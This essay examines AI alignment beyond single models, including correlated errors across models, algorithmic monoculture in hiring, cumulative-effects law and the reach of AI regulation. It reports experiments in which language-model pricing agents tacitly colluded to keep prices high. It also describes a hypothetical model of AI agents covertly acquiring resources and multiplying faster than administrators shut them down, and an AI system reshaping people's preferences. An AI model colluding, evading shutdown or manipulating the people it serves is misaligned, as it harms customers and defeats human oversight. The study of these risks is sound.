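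People don't err independently either. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists succeeded and failed together more than two AI models did. But the models' shared failures depended on skin colour. They failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independence predicts on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. A hospital that replaced the dermatologists with the models might therefore reduce shared failure overall but make it less equal across skin colours.

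### Shared flaws or hard cases

Systems can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose a tenth of cases are hard, and two systems each fail on 55% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Each system fails on 10% of cases overall, so if their failures were independent across all cases, both would fail on 1% of them. But if their failures are independent only within the hard cases and within the easy ones, both fail on 3.25%.

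Toups and colleagues chose not to correct for the difficulty of individual cases, because a case that is hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They easily labelled a sample of facial expressions that all three commercial services had misread. They also calculated that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of the cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

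Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, corrected for question difficulty when they reanalysed language models' results on a popular benchmark. Much of the models' apparent excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, the researchers could estimate a question's difficulty only from how many models got it wrong, so questions in a blind spot shared by every model would look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to err independently. The researchers had to add other companies' models to the comparison to see that OpenAI's models agreed unusually often.

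They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so shared failure is hardest to detect when it is most complete. Whether the models share a flaw or the case is simply hard makes no difference to a person whom every bank rejects, but it does affect the remedy. Using more varied models could help with a shared flaw, whereas a hard case may require better information about the applicant.

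### Do different language models help?

An employer might hope to avoid sharing its competitors' mistakes by choosing a different model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this would help. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On a set that usually had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Part of this agreement is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the more accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not bring more variety.

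This also affects assessments at the lower levels. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Switching to another kind of grader may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of a different type of AI judge.

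Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms with the same vacancy each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were failures.

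In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten language models to choose between two applicants for vacancies in 76 occupations, varying the name and graduation year of one applicant. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the rival. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, about 1% would be excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base versions of the models, which are trained only to predict text, and 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants.

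Most of the increase came from the trained models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would presumably welcome. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. Exclusion averaged 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. Bone and colleagues used short, structured profiles rather than full CVs. They also did not measure whether the excluded applicants would have done the job badly, so they could not determine how much of the exclusion was mistaken.

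In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that exclusion from interviews is the wrong thing to count. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs and employers fill every job, ten people will go without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. An applicant whom every firm ranks second can still miss out if each firm has a different first choice. Kim and colleagues found support for this argument when they simulated a market with a fixed number of jobs. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the same people received several offers and could choose among them.

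The objection is convincing when the number of places is fixed, but it doesn't apply to speech recognition, where helping one customer takes nothing away from another. It applies less to loans, if banks lend to everyone who scores above some threshold. Even in hiring, the objection concerns how many people go without work, not which people. Hedden and Raghavan show that sharing an algorithm can make it more or less likely that a whole social group is excluded, depending on how biased the available algorithms are.

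### When a better algorithm leaves every firm worse off

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the employers who choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analyse two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a more accurate algorithm. The two firms' recruiters rank candidates independently, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

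Suppose there are three candidates, and that one is excellent and the other two are no use to the firm. Recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either is wrong, it is equally likely to put that candidate second or third. These are a firm's chances of hiring the excellent candidate:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
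|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Whatever the rival does, the firm is better off with the algorithm. But when both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, which is slightly worse than if both had kept their recruiters. The algorithm is better at making the first choice, but if it ranks the excellent candidate last, neither firm hires that person. With two independent teams of recruiters, the second may still hire the candidate if the first does not.

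Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. One is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in each is still better on average than its second choice:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

Here π and σ are independent rankings, π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates that π ranks first and second, and σ₁ is the value of the candidate that σ ranks first. This condition means that the firm choosing second does better with a new ranking than with the rest of its rival's list. The other condition is that the firm choosing second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is then more likely to have left a good candidate behind. If both conditions hold, then for recruiters of any given accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, leaving them jointly worse off.

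Sharing the algorithm hurts both firms only if it is more accurate than their own recruiters, but not by too much. In the three-candidate example, it must rank the excellent candidate first between about 56% and 62.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiters, and above it, the added accuracy outweighs the loss of a second opinion. Under one standard model of ranking errors, however, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can even help when there are many candidates.

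The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small, about 4% in one and well under 1% in another with three firms. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later set a limit on the loss for any number of firms and algorithms. When no firm can gain by switching its source of advice, the firms together get at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. This assumes that no hire has negative value and that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Losing half the value would still be serious, but the result only limits the worst case and does not predict how large the loss will be.

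In Kim and colleagues' simulated market, employers made the worst hires of any arrangement with language models when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when each used a recent model from one of several companies. Those models shared more mistakes than a random selection did, so accuracy mattered more than variety in that comparison. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm could keep the benefit of independent opinions by combining many algorithms, but they are unsure whether this is practical. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one shared algorithm than in many.

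### Pricing agents that serve their owners

Customers can lose even if each firm's AI system serves its owner well. Suppose two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing to supply, and each one's daily sales are

sales = 12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If each shop chooses the best price for that day, given the other's price, both will charge $4 and earn $32. If both charge $6, they each earn $36, while customers pay 50% more per item and buy 25% less. One shop could cut its price to $4.50 and earn $40.50 that day. But if its rival responds and both go back to $4, the shop gains $4.50 once and then earns $4 less every day than if it had kept its price at $6. A pricing agent that aims for long-term profit therefore has a reason to stay at $6, even if nobody has told it to cooperate.

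*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would behave this way. Two models each set prices for one simulated firm. After every round, each model saw both prices and its own product's sales. The instructions asked for the highest long-term profit, without suggesting collusion or mentioning that the competitor was also an AI system. The models could not exchange messages and were not given the formula that determined sales. They quickly and consistently settled on prices above the competitive level.

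Harmless-looking wording in the prompts affected how high the prices went. One prompt repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. A regulator would find nothing about fixing prices in either. Both led to prices that were too high, but the first produced profits close to those of a single company that owned both firms.

To find out why the models kept prices high, Fish and colleagues returned some simulations to an earlier point and replaced the model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The model then charged substantially more. The models also tended to respond to a competitor's low price with several rounds of low prices, which is how economists expect firms to discourage each other from undercutting. Earlier experiments found similar behaviour in simpler learning algorithms, but only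 after long training. In the 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for the newer model GPT-5.2 and when the two firms use different pricing algorithms.

This kind of cooperation extends beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which trading agents tacitly collude in an electricity market.

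Each pricing agent is well aligned with its owner's instructions, though not with the customers' interests. Testing a single agent can still help, since a tester could play the competitor, cut the price and see whether the agent retaliates. To find out what customers would pay, the tester would also need to know how the other firms' agents respond and how many firms use them. The experiments used simulated markets, so they show that the mechanism works but not how much it has raised real prices.

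### Indicators from ecology

Ecologists model systems in which no single organism determines the outcome. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI with indicators derived from such models, and give three examples based on models of populations and ecosystems.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) applies a population model to a more specific danger, that AI agents might secretly acquire resources and use them to start more agents. Some animals do better in large groups, so a population below a certain size dies out while a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. Cooperating agents could have a similar threshold if a larger group is more capable and so can add members faster.

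In an invented example, administrators find and shut down 10% of such agents every week, and each agent starts 0.0001 × N new ones, where N is the current number of agents. The weekly change is then

change in N = N × (0.0001N − 0.1)

The threshold for growth is 1,000 agents. A group of 500 loses 50 and gains 25, so it shrinks, while a group of 2,000 loses 200 and gains 400. If two shrinking groups of 600 began to cooperate, the combined group would grow, even though no agent had become more capable. An assessor who tested the agents individually, or watched only one group of 600, would have no warning of this growth.

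An indicator based on this model would compare how fast agents start other agents with how fast people shut them down, and track how both rates change with the size of the group. Cloud companies and developers might have some of this information, but it would leave out agents that have hidden themselves. *Ecology of AI Agents* offers a minimal mathematical model and does not count real agents. The threshold also depends on how much cooperation helps, which an assessor would have to measure before relying on a forecast. Even a good forecast would predict only how the group grows, not whether the agents were doing what anyone had asked.

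### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can do this work more cheaply, institutions will depend less on people and may pay less attention to what they want. Each decision to replace a person could be sensible for whoever makes it, and a company or country that held back might fall behind its competitors.

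This could happen even if every system followed its owner's instructions. At the ecosystem level, the target would be for people to keep enough influence to change course, which no single product can guarantee.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions does not by itself mean losing power permanently. People may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the AI system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who argues that the loss would be permanent has to explain why all of these would stop working. Someone could also object that well-aligned assistants would warn their users about the danger and help them organize against it. A warning may not be enough if any firm that acts on it alone still loses business, but it could help voters demand a rule that applies to every firm.

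The disagreement is therefore partly about how easily people could reverse the change, which researchers could measure. They could ask a tax office to work without its AI systems for a week and record how much it gets done, or check how often officials overrule a system and whether their decisions take effect. They could also track whether a government's income still depends on people's wages. Growing use of AI would support the worry about disempowerment only if measures like these also showed people losing the ability to take decisions back from AI systems.

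### Why this level is hard to assess

Researchers can't observe the same labour market both with and without AI, and people who don't use AI are a poor control group because other people's use affects them too. For example, comparing users of the Freelancer.com writing tool only with non-users would have understated its effect, because employers also gave less weight to the non-users' letters. Comparing whole markets that adopt AI at different times is better, but there are far fewer markets than people, and markets that adopt early may differ from the rest.

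The data usually belong to companies that have reasons not to share them. Toups and colleagues note that a company often can't see other companies' decisions, so it may not know that some people are failing everywhere. For pricing, the law can encourage secrecy. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises clients not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could interpret publication as collusion.

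Some measurements don't require companies to reveal their customers' records. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards already contain many models' answers to the same questions, so their organizers could report shared errors alongside the usual scores. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators give firms' hiring systems a standard audit and measure how much their biases overlap. An audit that used the same invented applicants for every firm would show which applicants every system rejects. New York City already requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but auditing each company separately would miss this overlap.

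Slow effects are a problem because AI systems change faster than their consequences appear. By the time a five-year study of older workers' careers is complete, employers will have replaced the models several times. Sudden failures attract attention, but Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that sharing an algorithm can cause low-level harm that persists without anyone noticing. Repeating a fixed test every year, as in the data that Toups and colleagues used, shows how shared failure changes as companies update their systems, but not what happens to the people who were rejected.

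Even a clear change usually has several possible causes. Fish and colleagues cite research showing that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others, but those firms may have been growing more powerful anyway. Suppose fuel prices rise by 8% in towns where both petrol stations adopt AI pricing and by 5% in towns where neither does. The extra three points could come from the pricing agents, or the stations may have adopted them in towns where they expected more traffic. Towns where only one station adopted AI pricing would help separate these explanations. If prices there also rose by 8%, growing demand or something one agent does alone would be the more likely cause. If they rose by only 5%, that would be evidence that the extra increase depends on the two agents responding to each other.

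## Which level a claim of alignment belongs to, and who answers for it

Even if researchers showed that pricing agents had raised fuel prices, people would disagree about whether to call the agents misaligned, because each agent did what its owner asked. Some would say that the agents are aligned and that the prices are a matter for competition law. Others would say that the owners aligned the individual agents but nobody aligned the group, or that the fuel market is misaligned. The view people take affects whether they expect the developer, the petrol station or a public authority to act.

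### Alignment as a property of the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call an AI system misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they set other definitions aside. They worry much more about job losses, inequality and the erosion of trust than about a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But they think these harms come from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests. A model that follows its user's intent more closely would not prevent them, so the remedies are a matter of policy.

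OpenAI's public reporting also concentrates on the model. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (2026) explains how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, and came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. According to Großmann, the framework counts unauthorized, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm.

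A reviewer who separates misalignment from harm can distinguish two situations that a definition based on harm would confuse. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) discusses a dormant wiki that filled up with posts by AI agents. The posts caused no measurable harm but could still show that something was wrong with the agents. The German social courts, by contrast, are under real strain, although the models that wrote the claims may have done just what the claimants wanted.

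Großmann rejects the idea that aligning models is enough, but gives a good argument for fixing the target in advance. If an AI system in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, people at the time would reasonably have called the system aligned. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, the system would count as misaligned under a definition based on consequences, and the verdict could change again a decade later. No test in 2000 could have settled the matter. Intentions are nearly as flexible, because people can say after almost any bad outcome that they never intended it. A tester therefore needs a target stated beforehand.

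This argument works less well as an excuse when the harm was foreseeable. Suppose a court has published its spare capacity, and a company is about to release the button that files appeals automatically. The company can write a limit on filings into the system's target before release. If the system ignores the limit, it is misaligned, and a tester can show it. If the company leaves the limit out, the system may be aligned and still overwhelm the court, because the company chose a poor target. The narrow definition still holds in this case, but knowing that the system is aligned is then little help in judging whether the company should have released the product.

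What developers can foresee also changes with time. Großmann imagines a drug company that uses AI to improve a protein interaction for a medicine. The help is harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a similar interaction. Nobody could fairly blame the system or its developer for help given before then, but a developer who learns of the pathogen has to reconsider the target. Similarly, the first company to sell a claim-writing assistant may not have expected the courts to struggle, but a company that launches one now can read the courts' figures.

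Developers could try to train models to avoid side effects in general. Großmann mentions a 2020 proposal by Krakovna and colleagues for agents that preserve the ability to carry out future tasks, which can reduce side effects in controlled settings but is much harder to apply in society. This approach would probably not help the court either, because an agent that files one appeal changes almost nothing and so has no noticeable side effect to avoid. The agent would need a count of the other appeals arriving, which someone outside the model would have to supply.

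The rest of the narrow view depends on institutions doing their jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that they always will. When a car injures someone, investigators can often trace the injury to a fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive after many years, market pressure did not make the companies serve society well, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media, so they recommend gathering evidence and setting standards early. Großmann agrees that people and institutions shape AI's effects, but adds that institutions also adapt to AI and can create new risks when they do. For example, when employers stopped trusting cover letters and relied more on reputation scores, they put applicants who had no reputation yet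 at a disadvantage.

Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, is suspicious of companies that present catastrophic risk mainly as a problem of technical alignment, because the solution they propose could bring them trillions of dollars and enough power to rival democratic institutions. This is a good reason not to leave safety to the developers, but it doesn't count against the narrow definition of alignment. Casper also complains that people confuse alignment with safety, and a narrow definition makes that mistake easier to spot.

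### Alignment established again at each level

Großmann argues for establishing alignment again at each level, based on what a test can justify. Suppose a company justifies releasing an agent by showing that its model is aligned. This justification works only if the agent stays aligned when it meets other agents. If the company needs a separate test for the group, the model's alignment was not enough to justify the release. The same question comes up when the group deals with customers, competitors and public offices.

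The evidence for this is weaker than it may look. Großmann relies partly on team experiments by Shen, De Marzo, Bajaj and their colleagues. He acknowledges that these experiments use different definitions of alignment and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Perhaps the agents had small faults that only became visible in a group. This makes little difference to someone deciding whether to release a product, because nobody has perfectly aligned agents, and good results for single agents did not reliably predict how teams of them would behave.

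The demand for tests ends at the whole ecosystem, since there is no larger collection of AI systems above it. A reviewer can also skip a test when there is good reason to think that a verdict carries over, as it does for false statements in a pile of letters. Großmann's rule is therefore most useful as a default that evidence can override, because otherwise companies would have to run tests from which they could learn nothing new.

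The demand doesn't end, though, because the target moves over time. When AI systems cause the change, Großmann calls it "performative target shift". Suppose 30% of people think an AI agent should be allowed to sign contracts for its user, and five years after such agents become common, 70% do. An agent that signs contracts would fail a test based on majority opinion in the first year and pass it in the sixth, with no change in its behaviour. If the agents persuaded people, the pass is poor evidence that they serve people well.

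An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, compares alignment to raising children and running an economy. Parents keep adjusting as a child grows, and central banks never finish their work. One reader replied that an automated system that managed and negotiated well all the time would count as a solution. That is a fair use of "solve", since a thermostat solves the problem of a cold room by repeatedly adjusting the heating. But someone would still have to check what goal the automated system was adjusting towards.

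It can be reasonable to keep checking a system indefinitely, just as airlines inspect their aircraft for as long as they fly them. A company can decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, such as a different model, a new tool or ten times as many users. The greater difficulty is that a labour market has no owner to reassess it, as a developer can retest its model or a company its product.

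### Firms, markets and cultures

Some researchers want to apply the idea of alignment to these larger wholes. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Leech (2022), in *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, start from what they call an alignment interface, the boundary between two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its AI system, or AI companies and governments. They expect the problems at different boundaries to affect each other strongly, whereas researchers usually study one boundary and assume they can treat the others separately. For example, a narrow AI system that was very good at predicting and persuading people would be a problem for its developer and could also change politics.

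They also point out that agents are often made up of other agents. People can usefully describe both a company and its employees as having goals. Game theory covers relations between agents of the same kind, such as two rival companies, but we have no equally good mathematics for relations between a whole and its members. A theory of those relations could describe a movement that gains power by turning its followers into cultists. Richard Ngo's *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* belongs to the same line of research. "Scale-free" means that the theory would represent an agent, its parts and the groups it belongs to with the same kind of mathematical object. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of five to ten people work full time in this field.

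It is hard to say when a group counts as an agent, and Kulveit admits in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) to having no satisfactory answer yet. Kulveit usually asks whether attributing beliefs and goals to the group helps to predict what it does, a test based on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A corporation normally passes, but a crowd in a shopping centre does not.

One reader of Kulveit's essay suggested a more formal test. A choice counts as intended if some combination of goal and belief would make it better than every alternative. Suppose two people each have to choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin, and both choose to toss. Each person may have intended to toss, since someone who wants to avoid matching the other person, and believes that the other can guess any fixed choice, does best by tossing. But by this test the pair did not intend the two tosses, because no shared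 goal would make them the pair's best choice. If the pair wanted two heads, they would do better to choose heads outright, and if they did not care about the result, tossing would be no better than anything else.

Tests like these separate some of the earlier examples. The two shops that kept their prices at $6 behaved exactly as a single company that owned both would have, since $6 maximises their joint profit. Treating the pair as one profit-seeking agent therefore predicts their behaviour well. In the market for cover letters, by contrast, nobody gained from letters becoming less informative, and attributing a goal to the market would not have helped anyone predict the change.

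Even if a whole does behave like an agent, somebody has to decide whose purposes it should serve. For the shops, that means choosing between owners and customers. Society as a whole may not have a consistent purpose at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies on AI-written applications:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
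| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So whichever policy the ecosystem follows, a majority would prefer one of the others.

Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Leech call a person or group with such conflicts "self-unaligned", and warn that an apparently aligned AI system might gain by making the people it serves more consistent. In the example, the system would only have to persuade Group 3 to move A to the top of its list. A would then beat both other policies, giving the system a clear target that it had helped to create.

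In 2025, Gabriel and Keeling proposed dealing with disagreement by using a fair procedure to choose principles for AI. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but notes that people then have to agree on what makes a procedure fair. The worry about gradual disempowerment suggests a more modest target, that people keep enough influence to change course. All three groups could accept that target without agreeing on a policy, although a group that already had the policy it wanted might prefer to make it permanent.

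Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, objected to the whole approach in a comment on the announcement by Kulveit, Gavenčiak and Leech. He argued that the boundary between developers and a powerful AI system is far harder and more lethal than any other, and that working on it takes skills that have almost nothing in common with politics. He thought that putting all the boundaries in one diagram encourages people to work on the easier ones and believe they are helping with the hard one. A reply in the same discussion argued that AI will probably advance gradually enough that no single system becomes stronger than the rest of the world. People would then have to align an ecosystem, which would include coordinating to prevent a superintelligent agent without limits from forming.

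The dispute seems to depend largely on whether one system could overpower all the others, though another participant doubted that this was the real disagreement. If one could, a failure in that model would decide what happened at every higher level. If none could, aligned models would not prevent high fuel prices, but people would still need them. Work on markets therefore does not replace work on models in either case.

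Calling a market misaligned is useful when the speaker can name a target for the market and something that could steer it there. Competition law provides both, since it aims at competitive prices and gives an authority the power to fine companies. If the speaker can't name both, it is clearer to say that the market works badly and for whom.

### Levels of values

Hou and Green (2023), in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, distinguish individual, organizational, national and global levels of alignment. These levels concern whose values count, rather than what kind of thing a reviewer judges. The paper's main example is social media moderation. A company may rank posts by how much attention they attract because this raises its income, while users would be better off with less divisive material. American law requires companies to remove little beyond criminal content and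 material that infringes copyright. A company can therefore obey American law and still contribute to violence in another country, as Hou and Green think happened in Myanmar.

These levels are independent of the ones used so far. A reviewer can judge a single post by the values of its author, the company, the country or humanity, and can judge the combined effect of all moderation systems by any of the same four. "Misaligned at the national level" could therefore mean either that a system conflicts with a country's values or that all the systems in a country produce a bad result together, and anyone who uses the phrase should say which they mean.

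Hou and Green believe that AI cannot truly be aligned with human values until all four levels are aligned with each other. They compare a partial solution to squeezing a water balloon, which bulges out somewhere else. This is a very high standard, because countries, and the people within them, disagree about free speech. Hou and Green accept that international rules on moderation are not feasible at present and offer their framework mainly as a way to locate conflicts. It does this well. In the fuel price case, it would show at once that the pricing satisfies the owners' values but not the customers'.

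### Stating a claim at the level of its evidence

Vishwarupe and colleagues' alignment profile tries to prevent claims from going further than their evidence. It is a short form with six fields, and "not measured" is an acceptable answer in most of them. Here is how the maker of the cover-letter assistant might complete it, with invented results:

| Field | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Deployment: applicants who use the assistant send accurate letters |
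| Evidence about the model | Trained to follow a written specification; invented no qualifications in 3,000 independent test requests |
| Evidence about interaction | Asked about missing details in 140 of 200 test conversations; help with checking the letter: not measured |
| Scaffolding | The March system prompt with a confirmation step, unchanged throughout |
| Context of use | 200 paid testers applying for invented office jobs in English; no employers |
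| Scope of the claim | With this model and prompt, few invented qualifications in requests like those tested |

The last field is much narrower than the first. The company wanted to claim that applicants send accurate letters, but its testers never sent any, and it did not check whether they could spot mistakes. Its best evidence is the 3,000 clean tests, which put the rate of invented qualifications below about 0.1% for requests of that kind. A reader who saw only an overall score would not know any of this.

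Vishwarupe and colleagues designed the form for research papers and describe it as an aid to honesty, not a certificate. If a company wrote "not measured" in every awkward field but still claimed that its product was aligned in everyday use, a reviewer could point to the contradiction. This depends on somebody reading the form critically, and a company selling a product has less reason than a scientist to invite such a reader. Vishwarupe and colleagues also leave open how to compare profiles from different laboratories. They suggest that existing benchmarks could fill some of the gaps their audit found. For instance, Chatbot Arena could ask its visitors to rate how well an answer helped them check it.

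The form also covers nothing beyond the deployed product. Even a complete profile of the writing assistant would not mention employers who can no longer tell applicants apart. A seventh field could ask how many people the company expects to use the product, who will receive what it produces, and how much those recipients can handle. The answers would be enough to predict a backlog from the appeal button. They would not be enough to predict what cover letters do to hiring, but they would at least show that employers are affected and that nobody has studied how.

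### Small actions in environmental law

A form shows what a company knows, but it does not make anyone responsible for the total effect. This problem arose in American environmental law half a century ago. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Agencies that looked at one road or mine at a time could find each project's effects minor and approve every project.

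In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body that oversees the act, issued regulations to deal with this. They required an agency to consider a project's effects together with those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carried them out. Under the regulations, harm could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time". Agencies also could not avoid a finding of significance by dividing a project into small parts.

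To apply the rule, an agency chose something the project might damage, such as a trout stream, and decided how wide an area and how long a period to study. It estimated how other activities were affecting the stream, added the effects of the new project and compared the total with how much the stream could tolerate. Suppose trout begin to die when more than 100 tonnes of sediment a year reach the water. Existing roads contribute 90 tonnes, and two planned roads will contribute 4 tonnes each. A further road that adds 3 tonnes looks harmless by itself, but it brings the total to 101. The agency could still approve the road, because the act requires agencies to examine harm but does not require them to prevent it.

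The assessments often disappointed ecologists. Agencies could choose an area so small that it left out most of the other projects, or treat a stream already damaged by logging as the baseline. Agencies also often lacked information about other people's plans. A project's sponsor could admit that the total effect was bad but point out that its own share was tiny. In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig concluded that assessing projects one by one was a large part of the problem and recommended studying whole regions instead.

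The council removed the 1978 rule in 2020, restored its substance in 2022 and withdrew all of its regulations under the act in 2025. The act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, and the council advised them to do so whether or not those effects are called cumulative. In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to decide how broad their reviews should be. It ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the separate oil wells and refineries that the line would serve. Agencies may still add up small effects, but no general federal regulation now requires them to. California's environmental law still requires it for many projects.

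A similar rule for AI would have some of the same problems. The court in the earlier example can take 200 more filings a day. Suppose ten companies each sell an assistant that adds 40 filings a day. A company that considers only its own product will find 40 well within the limit, but the ten products together add 400. If each company has to count the others, the first five can launch and the sixth can't, although its product is identical. The companies would also have to know each other's numbers, which are usually secret.

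The court can do this sum more easily because it sees every filing and knows its own capacity. It could publish both figures and require large providers to tell it how many filings they expect. It could then share out the spare capacity or charge the companies for extra clerks, so that whoever arrives last does not bear the whole burden. This is close to the regional approach Duinker and Greig recommended, and nobody would have to settle whether any single appeal was wrong.

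The companies remain responsible under such an arrangement. Großmann wants it to stay clear who released an AI agent, gave it resources or made its actions possible, so that others can hold those people to account. A company can reasonably answer for the 40 filings that its own product adds, and for concealing that number if the court asks, but not for 400 that it had no means of seeing. Großmann also recommends that when AI agents begin to overwhelm a public system, developers and the institution work out a response directly with each other. They could do this before any law on the subject exists, but a company that cooperated alone might lose customers to one that did not.

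### How far AI laws reach

The main laws on advanced AI models do not clearly require anyone to add up ordinary uses of AI in this way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. This definition excludes aggregate harm of any size, because harm spread across a million separate letters does not come from a single incident. From 2027 a state office will publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, but it will not cover the effects of normal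 use.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, reports that from January 2027 the act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Audits should make the developers' statements more reliable, but an auditor who examines one developer at a time won't see what several of them cause together.

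The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider could hardly assess these risks by looking only at the model. However, the act's definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much cheaper model can write a long court claim, so a provider could argue that the definition excludes the risk of overloaded courts. Each provider also assesses only its own models. The act creates a scientific panel that can alert the authorities to danger, but its alerts mainly concern particular models too.

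| Law | Main duties of large developers | Highest level it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | A model and what it does in one incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Much the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Much the same, with an outside check on the developer |
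| European Union, AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Effects on society, but only through one provider's models |

Companies' documents suggest that they interpret these duties as concerning a few severe dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company meets the California law and the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act. Its main risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The manipulation category might cover some aggregate harm, because manipulation could build up across many conversations. Crowded courts and uninformative job applications do not fit any of the four categories.

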